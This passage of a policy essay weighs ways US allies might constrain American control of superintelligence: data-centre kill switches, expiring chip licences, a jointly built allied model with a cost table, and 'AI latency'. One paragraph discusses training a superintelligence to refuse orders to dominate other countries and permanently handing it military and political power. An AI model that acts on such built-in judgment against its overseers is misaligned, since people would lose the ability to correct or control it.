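Forethought also proposes giving allies "kill switches" that could destroy data centres in the United States. Allies would keep supplying advanced chips, and Washington would keep supplying frontier AI. The switches are meant to stop Washington from breaking this bargain once it had superintelligence, since allies could use them if it withdrew access. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project and mentions a variant in which the data centres are located somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

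A switch of this kind could work quickly and at any time. If it covered every large data centre, it would also limit the problem of copies, though it would miss a copy on a single server. It could still work against Forethought's main worry, that the United States will use enormous computing power to dominate its allies economically and militarily.

But such a threat could start the conflict it is meant to prevent. Italy's key let it withhold help with a launch, whereas a switch on a data centre in Virginia would let foreign governments destroy American property and services that American hospitals and banks rely on. In a serious quarrel, a president would have reason to disable the switches before anyone used them, and allies who expected this would have reason to use them first. The US government could also avoid the switches by moving its most important work to sites without them, perhaps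 in secret.

Defenders can reply that the danger of a mistake depends heavily on the design. If a switch only turns the computers off, and engineers can turn them back on, both sides have less to fear from a mistake. Allies could also require several governments to act together. Suppose each of five governments has a 1 per cent chance a year of triggering its switch by mistake, independently of the others. If any one of them can shut the data centres down, the chance of a false shutdown is about 5 per cent a year. If three must act, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. However, a hacker who found a flaw common to all the switches could defeat this protection.

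Large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so allies would have some warning of a relocation. The nuclear precedent is also fairly reassuring about the risk of conflict. Italy held a key to the Jupiter missiles, and the United States replaced them with submarines rather than threaten Italy over the key.

The reply addresses fears of conflict better than it addresses whether the switch would be useful. A brief, reversible shutdown is safer because it does less damage, but for the same reason it might not deter a government that expected to gain a permanent advantage. Forethought also expects allies to demand the switches only late, after the world has recognised what AGI means for security, yet it expects allies' influence to shrink as the United States pulls ahead. Washington would have most reason to agree earlier, while it still needs allied chips, but few governments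 would think to ask then.

Expiring chip licences would be closer to Italy's key, because allies would withhold permission instead of destroying anything. But the licences would cover only new chips.

Forethought also considers building the block into the model by training superintelligence to refuse to help crush other countries. Exact copies of the model would also refuse, but retraining it or building another model would weaken the protection. To make the refusal binding, the United States would have to hand military and political power to AI permanently, which Forethought admits might seem insane to Americans. It compares checking whether this commitment would hold to predicting who would win a civil war.

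### A model of the allies' own

An ally that switches off an American data centre may lose access to American AI in return. It could carry out a threat to switch one off more easily if it had another model to use.

Leicht has estimated what it would cost a group of allies to build a frontier model together. He puts the total at roughly $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
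|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and industry on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying about half of the existing allied AI companies | 25 |
| Supercomputers and rented chips until the new ones are running | 25 |
| Energy and power grids | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the early research | 3 |

These items total $486 billion to $511 billion. Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be well off, but thinks they are about the right size. In the interview with Reed, he said that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the price.

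Leicht would start the allied project to build a frontier model with the European Union, Canada and Australia. If all went well, they might have one after two years. Until then the project would need American chips and probably American coding agents, and Washington could withhold both. The allies would also have used most of their influence over the chip supply to protect the project, leaving little for any other demand. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen. He told Reed that no finance ministry would now happily pay its share of something with no clear business case.

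Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, suggest a cheaper alternative they call "AI latency". They take the idea from countries that could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but have chosen not to. Japan, for example, has a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium. Europe would similarly keep the ability to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis.

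This would require a permanent programme for adapting and distilling open-weight models, shared data and computers, engineers who know every stage of the work, governments that can switch suppliers, and an agreed trigger for starting the emergency effort. Ward-Jackson and McBride point to Singapore, whose state-backed SEA-LION programme adapts models such as Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen. They would begin with a coalition of willing countries instead of waiting for all of Europe to agree.

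The trigger may be the hardest part. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5 and list sudden export restrictions among the events that might activate it. A month after they published their proposal, Washington imposed such a restriction on Anthropic's models. But Britain was then reportedly asking the White House for an exemption and might not have wanted to declare a crisis in public. Fable returned after 19 days. In that time, a ministry that had practised switching models could have moved its work to another existing one, but nobody could have trained a large new model.

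Leicht doubts the value of any model that stays a few months behind the best. If Washington restricts access to the leading models, he argues, followers can no longer study or distil them and will fall further behind. If it doesn't, allies are better off buying American models. This is a strong argument against relying on a weaker model for cyber defence or military work, where an enemy may have a better one. It is less convincing for routine services, because access may stay open for years and then close suddenly, and a tax office that loses its supplier can manage with last year's model.

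Latency would therefore not let an ally block a decision in Washington, but it would make some refusals less harmful to the ally. A host with its own model for everyday government work could shut down an American data centre without halting work at its own tax office. It would have to keep spending to maintain that ability, because an AI team that stops practising, or a model that nobody updates, may be of little use after a year or two, whereas stored plutonium remains usable for decades.
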